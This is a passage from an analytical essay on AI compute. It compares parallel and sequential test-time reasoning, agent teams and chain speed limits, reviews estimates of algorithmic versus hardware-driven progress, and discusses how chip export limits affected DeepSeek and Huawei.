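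A model may reason for longer because it is struggling with a question. Muennighoff and colleagues found that when they kept only answers below a certain length, accuracy was higher for the shorter limits. The model tended to write less when it had started on the right approach, and more when it had to backtrack. So comparing long and short answers to the same question doesn't measure the effect of forcing a model to think longer. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) uses the link between length and accuracy in a voting rule that favours answers with shorter solutions. The rule beat ordinary voting on AIME but not clearly on GPQA.

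Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, investigated why refinement stalls. They tested three sequential methods with three models on two sets of olympiad-style mathematics problems and a set of games. In the first method, the model criticises and revises its last answer. In the second, it summarises its work and tries again. The third keeps a pool of 12 answers, and the model reads a random selection of them before writing each new one.

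In 53.8% of runs, the model settled within four rounds on a group of similar answers that it was then unlikely to leave. Some of these groups contained only wrong answers. With GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest of the three models, sequential methods did not consistently find correct answers to more problems than 60 independent attempts did.

Rance and colleagues then switched at random between the three models during a run, on the theory that different models might not get stuck in the same places. Early stalling fell by 21 percentage points, and the sequential methods found correct answers to 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than an equal number of parallel attempts did. But switching also made the models more likely to abandon correct answers. Final accuracy improved only when the researchers relied more on the strongest model toward the end, and then by about 2 points. They did not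 test frontier models.

### Combining the two

Several groups get their best results by combining parallel and sequential computation. *S* (2025) describes a method that solves programming problems by writing several solutions in parallel, debugging each one using test results, and then selecting the best. With a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the method beat a vote over 16 programs by 9.9% and debugging alone by 15.6%. The debugging baseline used much less computation than the vote because it wrote only one program and corrected it over two rounds.

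*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compares refinement with parallel attempts at equal token budgets on competitive programming problems. One answer per problem, at about 60,000 tokens, solved 34% of them. With 160,000 tokens, refinement solved about 49% and parallel attempts about 45%. Refinement stayed ahead at every budget, but its gains eventually levelled off. Combining the two methods, with up to 16 parallel threads that each ran 16 rounds of checking and refining, extended the gains up to 7.6 million tokens and outperformed GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting.

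This is the most informative of these results because the attempts had room to finish and the budgets reached millions of tokens. It suggests that parallel attempts are a decent but imperfect substitute for longer reasoning. At 100 tokens per second, generating each thread of about 475,000 tokens sequentially would take 79 minutes, while generating all 7.6 million tokens in one chain would take 21 hours. A company with plenty of chips might accept slightly less accuracy per token to save that much time.

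For the same total number of tokens, parallel attempts take somewhat less compute than a single chain, particularly when the chain is very long. This is because the number of token pairs that attention processes grows with the square of a chain's length. One chain of 100,000 tokens involves about 5 billion pairs, while 100 chains of 1,000 tokens involve only 50 million in total.

### Teams of agents

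An agent is a model that works toward a goal in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents in a team can divide a task instead of each attempting all of it, so using a team can help even where repeated attempts would fail.

Yubin Kim, Ken Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT tested when this works in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025). They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: independent agents, agents reporting to a coordinator, agents discussing the task as equals, and a mixture of the last two. They tested 180 configurations across models from three companies and four sets of tasks, keeping the tools the same and the token budgets similar.

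On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent. One agent could study a company's revenue while others looked at costs or competitors, and the coordinator combined their findings. On planning tasks from the video game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. Each item a player crafts uses up materials and changes what the player can make next, so little of the work can be divided among agents. The agents also used part of their budget on messages, which left less for planning.

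By the Google study's measure, independent agents multiplied errors 17.2-fold, while teams with a coordinator that could catch mistakes multiplied them 4.4-fold. Once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, adding more agents brought little benefit or made results worse.

The budget was fixed, so these results show how best to use a given amount of computation. A company with spare chips could give each agent in a team the same budget the single agent had. That should reduce the losses on the Minecraft tasks, but the steps would still depend on one another.

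### The Navier–Stokes agent run

Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to solve the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof.

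Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years for one agent at the same speed. If most of that work was necessary, parallel hardware cut the time to a result from decades to four days. Had the agents worked independently, each would have needed only a 1 in 3,300 chance of success to make it 95% likely that at least one would succeed.

Mathematics with computer-checked proofs is close to ideal for parallel search. A proof checker rejects every wrong proof, so it can pick out one correct proof among thousands of failed attempts. Mathematicians can also divide a long proof into lemmas, smaller results that agents can prove separately and then use without rechecking. Few other tasks have both advantages. For example, no checker can reliably judge a business strategy or a drug design within seconds.

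The run used many agents, but it also lasted 88 hours, long enough for one agent to write about 32 million tokens at 100 tokens per second. The result therefore doesn't show that many short attempts can replace long reasoning. One successful run also can't show how many agents were needed. A thousand agents might have found the proof in 100 hours, or might never have found it.

A dispute over credit makes the size of the search harder to judge. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the agents started with a promising method, they had a much smaller space to search than if they had found it themselves.

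### What sets the speed of one chain

The chips must finish one token before starting the next, and for each token they must read from memory every weight the model uses. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights per token, each stored in one byte. Eight H100s can together read about 27 trillion bytes per second, so reading the weights takes 3.7 milliseconds per token.

Processing the layers in order adds another 1.8 milliseconds, assuming two matrix multiplications per layer and, following Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 9 microseconds per multiplication. Adding chips divides the reading among them but does not shorten these delays.

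| H100s working on one chain | Reading weights | Fixed delays | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.7 ms | 1.8 ms | 180 |
| 64 | 0.47 ms | 1.8 ms | 440 |
| 512 | 0.06 ms | 1.8 ms | 540 |

Using 64 times as many chips makes the chain only three times as fast. Even this estimate is optimistic, because 512 H100s would have to communicate over the slower links between servers.

The same 512 chips produce far more tokens when they work on many chains. An engineer can split them into 64 groups of eight, each with its own copy of the model. As with a training batch, a group can use each weight it fetches for all its chains. The arithmetic for 100 tokens takes about 1.25 milliseconds, less than the time needed to read the weights, so each group can run 100 chains at nearly full speed. Together the groups run 6,400 chains and produce more than a million tokens per second, about 2,000 times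 as many as all 512 chips produce on one chain. The real advantage is smaller for long chains, because the chips also have to read stored attention data for each of them.

### Wafer-scale chips and speculative decoding

Cerebras's wafer-sized chip can hold 44 gigabytes of weights and read them at 21 petabytes per second, about 6,000 times as fast as an H100 reads its memory. The model in the example would need three such chips, and reading all its weights would take about 5 microseconds. The time per token would then depend almost entirely on arithmetic and on moving results across and between the wafers.

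In May 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured about 2,500 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that uses 17 billion parameters per token. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reached about 1,000. At 2,500 tokens per second, a million-token chain of reasoning takes less than seven minutes, compared with nearly three hours at 100 tokens per second. But memory capacity is a drawback, since a model with 2 trillion parameters at one byte each would fill 46 of Cerebras's wafer-sized chips.

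Speculative decoding speeds up a chain on ordinary chips. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, say four. The large model then checks all four in a single pass, which takes little longer than producing one token because reading the weights takes most of the time. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and adds one token of its own. If it accepts each guess with probability a, a pass yields on average

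(1 − a⁵) / (1 − a) tokens

With a = 80%, that is 3.4 tokens. If each guess takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, the chain runs about 2.8 times as fast. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, who described the method in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023), measured speedups of two to three times. Their rule for accepting guesses does not change the probabilities of the large model's outputs, so the answers are no worse.

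Speculative decoding uses spare parallel arithmetic capacity to speed up a single chain, but only where the text is easy to predict. At an acceptance rate of 80%, even unlimited guesses would yield at most five tokens per pass on average. The gain also shrinks when the chips are already busy with many chains, because they have less arithmetic capacity to spare.

### A comparison that would settle the question

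A good test would give one frontier model a million tokens per problem and split them three ways: one chain of a million tokens, ten chains of 100,000, and 100 chains of 10,000. If the model fills its context window, it should be able to summarise its work and continue, so that the window's size doesn't determine the result. With 1,000 problems, the three versions would use 3 billion tokens, which would cost about $30,000 at $10 per million tokens.

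The problems should include proofs and programs that a computer can check, questions without a checker, and simulations in which the experimenter can set the number of dependent steps. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) compares parallel attempts with self-revision on 350 tasks and points out that earlier comparisons don't show which method to choose for a given kind of task.

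For each version, the experimenters should record how often any attempt was correct and how often the system selected a correct answer. If the short attempts include a correct answer as often as the long chain does but the system fails to select it, better checkers would let companies replace long reasoning with more chips. If the short attempts don't include a correct answer, and the shortfall grows with the number of dependent steps, companies will need faster chains.

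The equivalent test for agent teams would run teams of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents on the same open mathematical problems. One series of runs would hold total tokens constant, and another would hold tokens per agent constant. Every team would start from the same published work.

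## How much past progress came from hardware

Since 2012, AI developers have increased training compute and improved their methods at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to progress. Most of that progress would have required the added compute if parallel hardware is the limit, but not if the limit is algorithms or data.

### Compute-efficiency gains

Researchers measure how much a new method improves on an old one by its compute-efficiency gain, the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If the old method needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, the gain is five.

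Suppose a company used the old method with 10²⁰ FLOP in 2019 and the new one with 10²² in 2022. To match its 2022 model with the old method, it would have needed 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 500 times its 2019 budget. More compute contributed a factor of 100 and the better method a factor of five. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 74% of the improvement and the method for 26%. This calculation assumes the better method gives the same factor of five at every budget, and much of the dispute about past progress is over that assumption.

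### The 22,000-fold estimate

The usual starting point is an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, amount of training text and loss on standard test texts. They then adapted the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and each token becomes more useful every year:

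loss = A/(N·e^(at))^α + B/(D·e^(bt))^β

Here t is time in years, and a and b are the rates at which developers learn to make better use of parameters and text. Compute is proportional to N × D, so compute efficiency grows at the rate a + b. In the fitted model, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The conference version by Ho and colleagues gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

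The trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold if extended from 2014 to 2023. (Later papers often quote this figure for 2012 to 2023.) Ho and colleagues estimate that compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years, which is 58% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. They also used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added. On this measure, larger models and more text produced 60–95% of the improvement, and better methods produced 5–40%. For example, scaling accounted for 81% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3.

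Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation. No two models in their data showed a gain even half that large. Their formula also can't separate gains due to better text from gains due to better use of the same text.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the formula treats all developers in a given year as equally good. Some have better methods than others, and this may affect how much text they use. If a developer with good methods can lead the field with a modest dataset, it has less reason to collect a huge one. The formula then underestimates the effect of more text and attributes too much improvement to the passage of time, which it counts as better methods. If the developers with the best methods also have the most text, the formula underestimates progress in methods. In Whitfill's simulations,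 true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

Whitfill thinks the direction of the bias is hard to know, but one comparison suggests an overestimate. Controlled experiments put the exponent β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. As a first approximation, that would mean Ho and colleagues overstated the annual rate ninefold. If the whole estimate were wrong by that much, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the model sizes in their data, and Whitfill accepts that the difference could have many other causes. Ho nevertheless called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter.

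### What small experiments can explain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They replaced the components of a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer one at a time, usually with older alternatives, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Modern component | Alternative | Gain |
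|---|---|---|
| Rescaling numbers before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU function between layers | GeLU function | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Older schedule | Less than 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, whereas multiplying the gains measured for each component separately predicts 21.7 times less. The separate tests probably overstate the gains because the components suit each other. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than in a Model T.

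Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so the estimates for them come from other papers: twofold for mixtures of experts, threefold for better text and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76. The figure of 22,000 is about 290 times larger.

### A lead that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain appears only at larger scale. They trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to about 20 million, and subtracted 1.9 from each loss, the part no model can remove. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the remaining loss by 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM. By these fits, the LSTM would need about 24 times the compute to match the transformer's gain from ten times, so the transformer's lead grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in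 compute.

The transformer's lead was about eightfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 29-fold at roughly 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the curves gives a 77-fold lead at the scale of 2017 models and about 1,300-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the scale used for 2023. Undoing four later changes to the transformer barely altered how fast its loss fell with compute, so these changes seem to help about equally at any scale.

The other scale-dependent change is how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In an influential 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into larger models. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their rule gives a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives about 10 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that switching to the Chinchilla rule makes little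 difference at 10²⁰ FLOP but yields a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²². They assume that developers followed the older rule, which isn't clear for many models.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

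The first two changes make up 88% of the log gain. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better text, other innovations or errors in their curves could explain the gap.

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP each, according to Epoch AI, so reaching 1.3 × 10²² FLOP means extrapolating by a factor of more than 100,000. The LSTM curve has to extend even further, because an LSTM would need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a 2023 transformer. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger, with the curves tied to their results at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total, so their dominance is a more reliable finding than the total itself.

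Better settings for large LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since researchers have put far more effort into scaling transformers. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers tend to have a bigger advantage on long texts.

### Comparisons of released models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, depends on training compute, release period and developer. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Other things being equal, ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%. Models from the last part of the period needed 7.5 times less compute than models from the first part to reach the same score.

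Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. The best model at the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2% after correction for guessing, and the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. They divide the improvement on a log-odds scale, where the odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones.

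| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 |
| Differences between the two developers | +0.3 |
| Features of the individual models | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

The first row is probably too high. Mertens and colleagues rely on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times as much as Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, that comes to between 1.2 and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With this range and the same slope, compute would contribute 1.7 to 2.3 of the 2.5 points, still most of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues found that compute remained the main factor when they left out every model whose compute estimate came from that outside source.

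Compute matters less away from the frontier, explaining only 32% of the variation across all 809 models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Including smaller developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Some of this saving comes from how compute was counted. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original, and the compute figure appears to leave out the larger model's training.

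The study also excludes reasoning models, because the data do not include the compute they use while reasoning. Adding the ten available reasoning models lowered the estimated contribution of training compute to frontier progress, though it remained the largest factor.

### The case for better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions similar to those in benchmarks. AI companies also pay experts to write problems and worked answers, and two suppliers of such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.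 Millidge concedes that the essay contains no detailed evidence, and proposes testing the claim by training old and new designs on both old and new text with the same compute.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small version of this experiment. They combined training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, because losses on different texts aren't comparable. Better text gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

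The two gains seem to overlap in part, although Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent. Independent gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold, but Patel and Han's estimate for both changes together is 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Their result also depends heavily on what they measured. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which most older web datasets were within threefold of each other in efficiency, at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP.

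Better data may matter less for frontier models than for small ones. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity, so poor text does it more harm, while a large one can learn from almost anything useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large model would have to train on many times. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Tillman, 2026) mentions a paper claiming that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

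*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) combines several of these explanations. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, changes to the learning algorithm have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73. Byrnes attributes this 600-fold reduction to better data (8-fold), cheaper hardware (6-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold) and more efficient code (2.5-fold). The total is solid, but the division is a guess, and Byrnes admits to having no experience training language models.

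Epoch AI's newsletter concludes that better data and scale-dependent methods both mattered. It credits data more for the most recent year, when models improved a lot even though training compute grew little.

### What operation counts leave out

Most of these estimates compare methods by counting operations, so they miss how well each method uses the hardware. They probably understate the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, because the transformer also suits parallel chips better.

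Suppose, as in the latency calculation for training runs, that each matrix multiplication and its exchange of results takes at least 9 microseconds. A one-layer LSTM that reads passages of 2,048 tokens has to do 2,048 multiplications in sequence in the forward pass and another 2,048 in the backward pass, so an update takes at least 37 milliseconds however many chips it uses. A 50-layer transformer has to do only 200 in sequence, so its update could take as little as 1.8 milliseconds. With a fixed deadline, the transformer can therefore spread its work over far more chips. Compute-efficiency gains don't include this benefit.

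Other improvements save time without saving operations. FlashAttention, a way of computing attention that moves less data to and from memory, made some early training setups three times as fast. Byrnes adds that people who measure progress by counting operations can mistake this kind of work for hardware progress. If a company buys more chips and its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, its engineers may bring it back to 60% with better code. From outside, the company seems to have only added compute, although it needed the better code to use all the new chips.

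Patel and Han think recent work on model design was valuable mainly because it let developers train huge models without the process becoming unstable or running out of memory. For many of the innovations, they consider this more important than the savings in operations.

### When a method pays off only at scale

If a method's advantage grows with compute, there is no single correct way to divide the credit for progress between the method and the compute. The table uses round numbers close to Gundlach and colleagues' estimates and assumes compute grew 5,000-fold between 2017 and 2023. Each entry is the compute an LSTM would need for the same performance, as a multiple of the 2017 budget.

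| | 2017 compute | 2023 compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1 | 5,000 |
| Transformer | 80 | 6.5 million |

Counting the switch to transformers before the growth in compute gives the switch a factor of 80, or 28% of the log improvement, while counting it afterward gives it a factor of 1,300, or 46%. Both figures are valid, because the extra factor of about 16 requires both the transformer and the compute. Ho and colleagues' Shapley values average over such orders to give a single number, but the two contributions still depend on each other. Mertens and colleagues assume that shared methods help by the same factor at every scale, so their estimate probably credits compute with some gains that also needed better methods.

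*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A above 100 doesn't increase C unless T also grows.

Scale dependence can also make a single invention look like years of steady progress. Byrnes imagines a world that switches to transformers in 2018 and invents nothing more. The transformer's lead over the LSTM keeps growing as compute grows, so a method like Ho and colleagues' would show continuing algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues find that modern mixture-of-experts transformers improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

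The second result depends on the assumption that mixtures of experts give the same twofold gain at any scale. Forethought cites two papers that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, and in both the gain grew with compute.

Forethought also estimates the efficiency gain that better methods would have produced if compute had not grown. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, it puts the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute, but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers. Without more compute, developers would also have lost the direct benefit of larger training runs, and they might have overlooked methods that look unimpressive in small tests.

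Most past gains at the frontier probably needed more compute, and roughly two-thirds of the growth in training compute since 2018 came from running more operations in parallel. But the extra compute would have achieved much less with LSTMs. Most of the evidence is about pretraining, and no comparable study separates the effect of compute from that of methods in the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models.

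### An experiment that would settle the shares

Data on released models probably can't settle the question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to measure algorithmic progress directly from such data, but there were too few comparable models across a wide enough range of compute to show whether the gains depend on scale. Whitfill recommends experiments that randomly assign compute and methods.

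A larger version of Patel and Han's experiment would do this for pretraining. Researchers could train each of four recipes (an LSTM, the 2017 transformer and two later designs) on each of three text collections, from 2019, 2022 and 2025, at five budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the 60 runs would take about 93,000 H100-hours, or roughly $280,000 at $3 an hour. Careful tuning would multiply that cost several times, and the LSTMs would add to it because they use the chips less efficiently. A large company could still afford this, but it is far more computing than Gundlach and colleagues used for their final experiments, which ran on eight older GPUs in three days.

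The researchers should measure both loss on several fixed texts and benchmark scores, because filtered data may improve one more than the other. They should also record how long each run takes on 8, 64 and 512 chips, which would show how much of the transformer's advantage comes from using parallel hardware well.

If the transformer's lead stops growing above 10¹⁹ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues' account can't explain the large efficiency gains. If the lead reaches several hundredfold at 10²² FLOP while the benefit of newer text shrinks, compute and scale-dependent methods account for most of the progress in pretraining. If newer text still gives a 12-fold gain at that scale, Millidge's explanation would apply to much larger models than anyone has tested.

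## What happens when chips are scarce

If better ideas can make up for fewer chips, a developer that can't buy enough chips should be able to keep up with one that can. US export rules have provided a rough test since October 2022, when they cut companies in China off from the best AI chips.

### Export limits on chip links

The first rules restricted a chip only if it exceeded a limit on arithmetic speed and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. A fast chip with slower links remained legal to sell, presumably because it would be less useful in a large cluster.

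Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. It cut the speed of the links within a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, and slowed a kind of high-precision arithmetic that AI training doesn't use (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*). The H800 did AI arithmetic as fast as the H100. In October 2023 the US government dropped its test for link speed and based its limits mainly on arithmetic speed, so Nvidia could no longer sell the H800 in China either.

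### How DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 GPUs in less than two months. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1/150 of the compute used to train Grok 4.

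The links mattered because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each expert layer has 256 experts spread over eight servers, and the router picks eight experts for every token, so most tokens have to travel between servers. DeepSeek (2024) estimated that this communication takes about as long as the arithmetic, so a chip that did one after the other would be idle about half the time.

DeepSeek's engineers recovered most of that time. Splitting individual layers across chips saves memory but is the method that depends most on fast links within a server, so they avoided it and saved memory in other ways, such as recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them. They also restricted each token's eight experts to at most four servers, so a chip sends at most four copies of the token over the slow network instead of as many as eight. Each receiving server then passes the token to its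 experts over faster internal links. Sending tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers halved the traffic in that direction.

The most important step was a schedule called DualPipe, which works on two portions of the batch at once, one in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. The chip does arithmetic for one portion while data for the other is travelling, so communication adds almost no time if the arithmetic takes at least as long.

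These methods had drawbacks. DualPipe keeps two copies of the parameters in memory, and up to 20 of the H800's 132 blocks of arithmetic units handled messages instead of doing training calculations. Pipeline stages also spent about 2 seconds of each 20-second update waiting. Smaller batches would have increased that share, because they give the pipeline fewer portions to work on. The measured speed implies about 63 million tokens per update, far more than the 17 million at which Merrill and colleagues' critical batch size levelled off.

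Zhao and colleagues report a utilisation of 39 to 44% of the chip's 16-bit peak, depending on how they count the operations in attention. Meta reported about the same for Llama 3.1 405B on unrestricted H100s. The comparison slightly overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because V3 did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. Nobody has published a run of the same model on H100s, so the exact slowdown from the H800's slower links is unknown. With good engineering, it was evidently small enough for the H800 to be a useful training chip, at least in a cluster of this size.

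The number of chips seems to have been a tighter limit. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000. DeepSeek compensated by reducing the arithmetic to about 250 billion operations per training token for V3, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek reports that V3 outperformed other open models and did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard benchmarks.

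So better design eliminated the need for roughly nine-tenths of the arithmetic in this case. But DeepSeek published its methods, and a company with 50 times as many chips can use them too. The often-quoted cost of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, and leaves out earlier research and test runs.

Slow links are a bigger problem for generating long answers quickly. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if V3's experts exchange data at 50 gigabytes per second, the usual speed between servers, communication alone takes 14.8 milliseconds per token, which limits a single answer to 67 tokens per second. In one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, with links of 900 gigabytes per second, the limit would be about 1,200. A million-token chain of thought would take about four hours with the slower links and 14 minutes with the faster ones. Both limits are theoretical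 best cases, and the lower one applies to H100s in ordinary clusters as much as to H800s.

### Huawei's larger groups of weaker chips

Huawei has tried to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin et al., 2025) describes a system that joins 384 Ascend 910 chips in 16 racks. Every chip can communicate with every other at nearly the same speed. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and the added delay is less than a microsecond.

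Each Ascend chip running DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second or generated 1,943 answer tokens per second. In DeepSeek's own service, each H800 averaged 4,026 prompt tokens or 1,850 answer tokens per second. The Ascend chip was faster on both measures despite having about three-quarters of the H800's peak speed on 8-bit numbers. But the comparison is biased toward Huawei, because its figures come from a controlled test and DeepSeek's come from a live service with changing demand.

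The 1,943 tokens per second are spread over many users, each of whom waits up to 50 milliseconds per token. When Zuo and colleagues lowered that limit to 15 milliseconds, each answer arrived more than three times as fast, but total output per chip fell 72%, to 538 tokens per second.

The extra chips use a lot of electricity. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix384 draws about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack, for about 1.7 times the arithmetic speed, so each operation takes about 2.3 times as much energy. Because Huawei made up for weaker chips by using more of them and faster links, its approach is better evidence that parallel hardware is valuable than that ideas can replace it.

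### The gap between Chinese and US models

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, May 2026) compared leading models on Epoch's capabilities index. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the most capable model with publicly available weights. It scored 152, close to OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 and 8 points behind GPT-5.5 from April 2026. That gap is about seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Another Epoch AI analysis from the same month estimated that open models in general lag closed ones by four months.

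A follower needs less compute than a leader, which may explain why companies with far fewer chips are only several months behind. A guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that better methods and data cut the training compute needed for a given capability about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. If those improvements spread to everyone, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute can match the leader's current model in about a year. At twofold a year it would take more than three years, and at 50-fold about seven months. Meanwhile, the leader can use the same improvements to move further ahead.

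Followers can also train on the output of stronger models, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's abilities while using 3% of its training compute. Epoch AI thinks distillation may help explain how DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months, but cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that it doesn't explain all of China's catching up. Distillation works only after someone has trained the stronger model, so its success isn't evidence that a company with few chips could have reached the frontier first.

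The remaining gap between Chinese and American AI companies isn't necessarily due to chips. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice problems for reinforcement learning, and a company with less money might fall behind even with the same hardware. On the other hand, Chinese companies can rent restricted chips in other countries, so they have more hardware than the rules suggest. The gap therefore shows that ideas, distillation and computing rented abroad can together keep a follower within months of the frontier, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

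### The shortage of 2026

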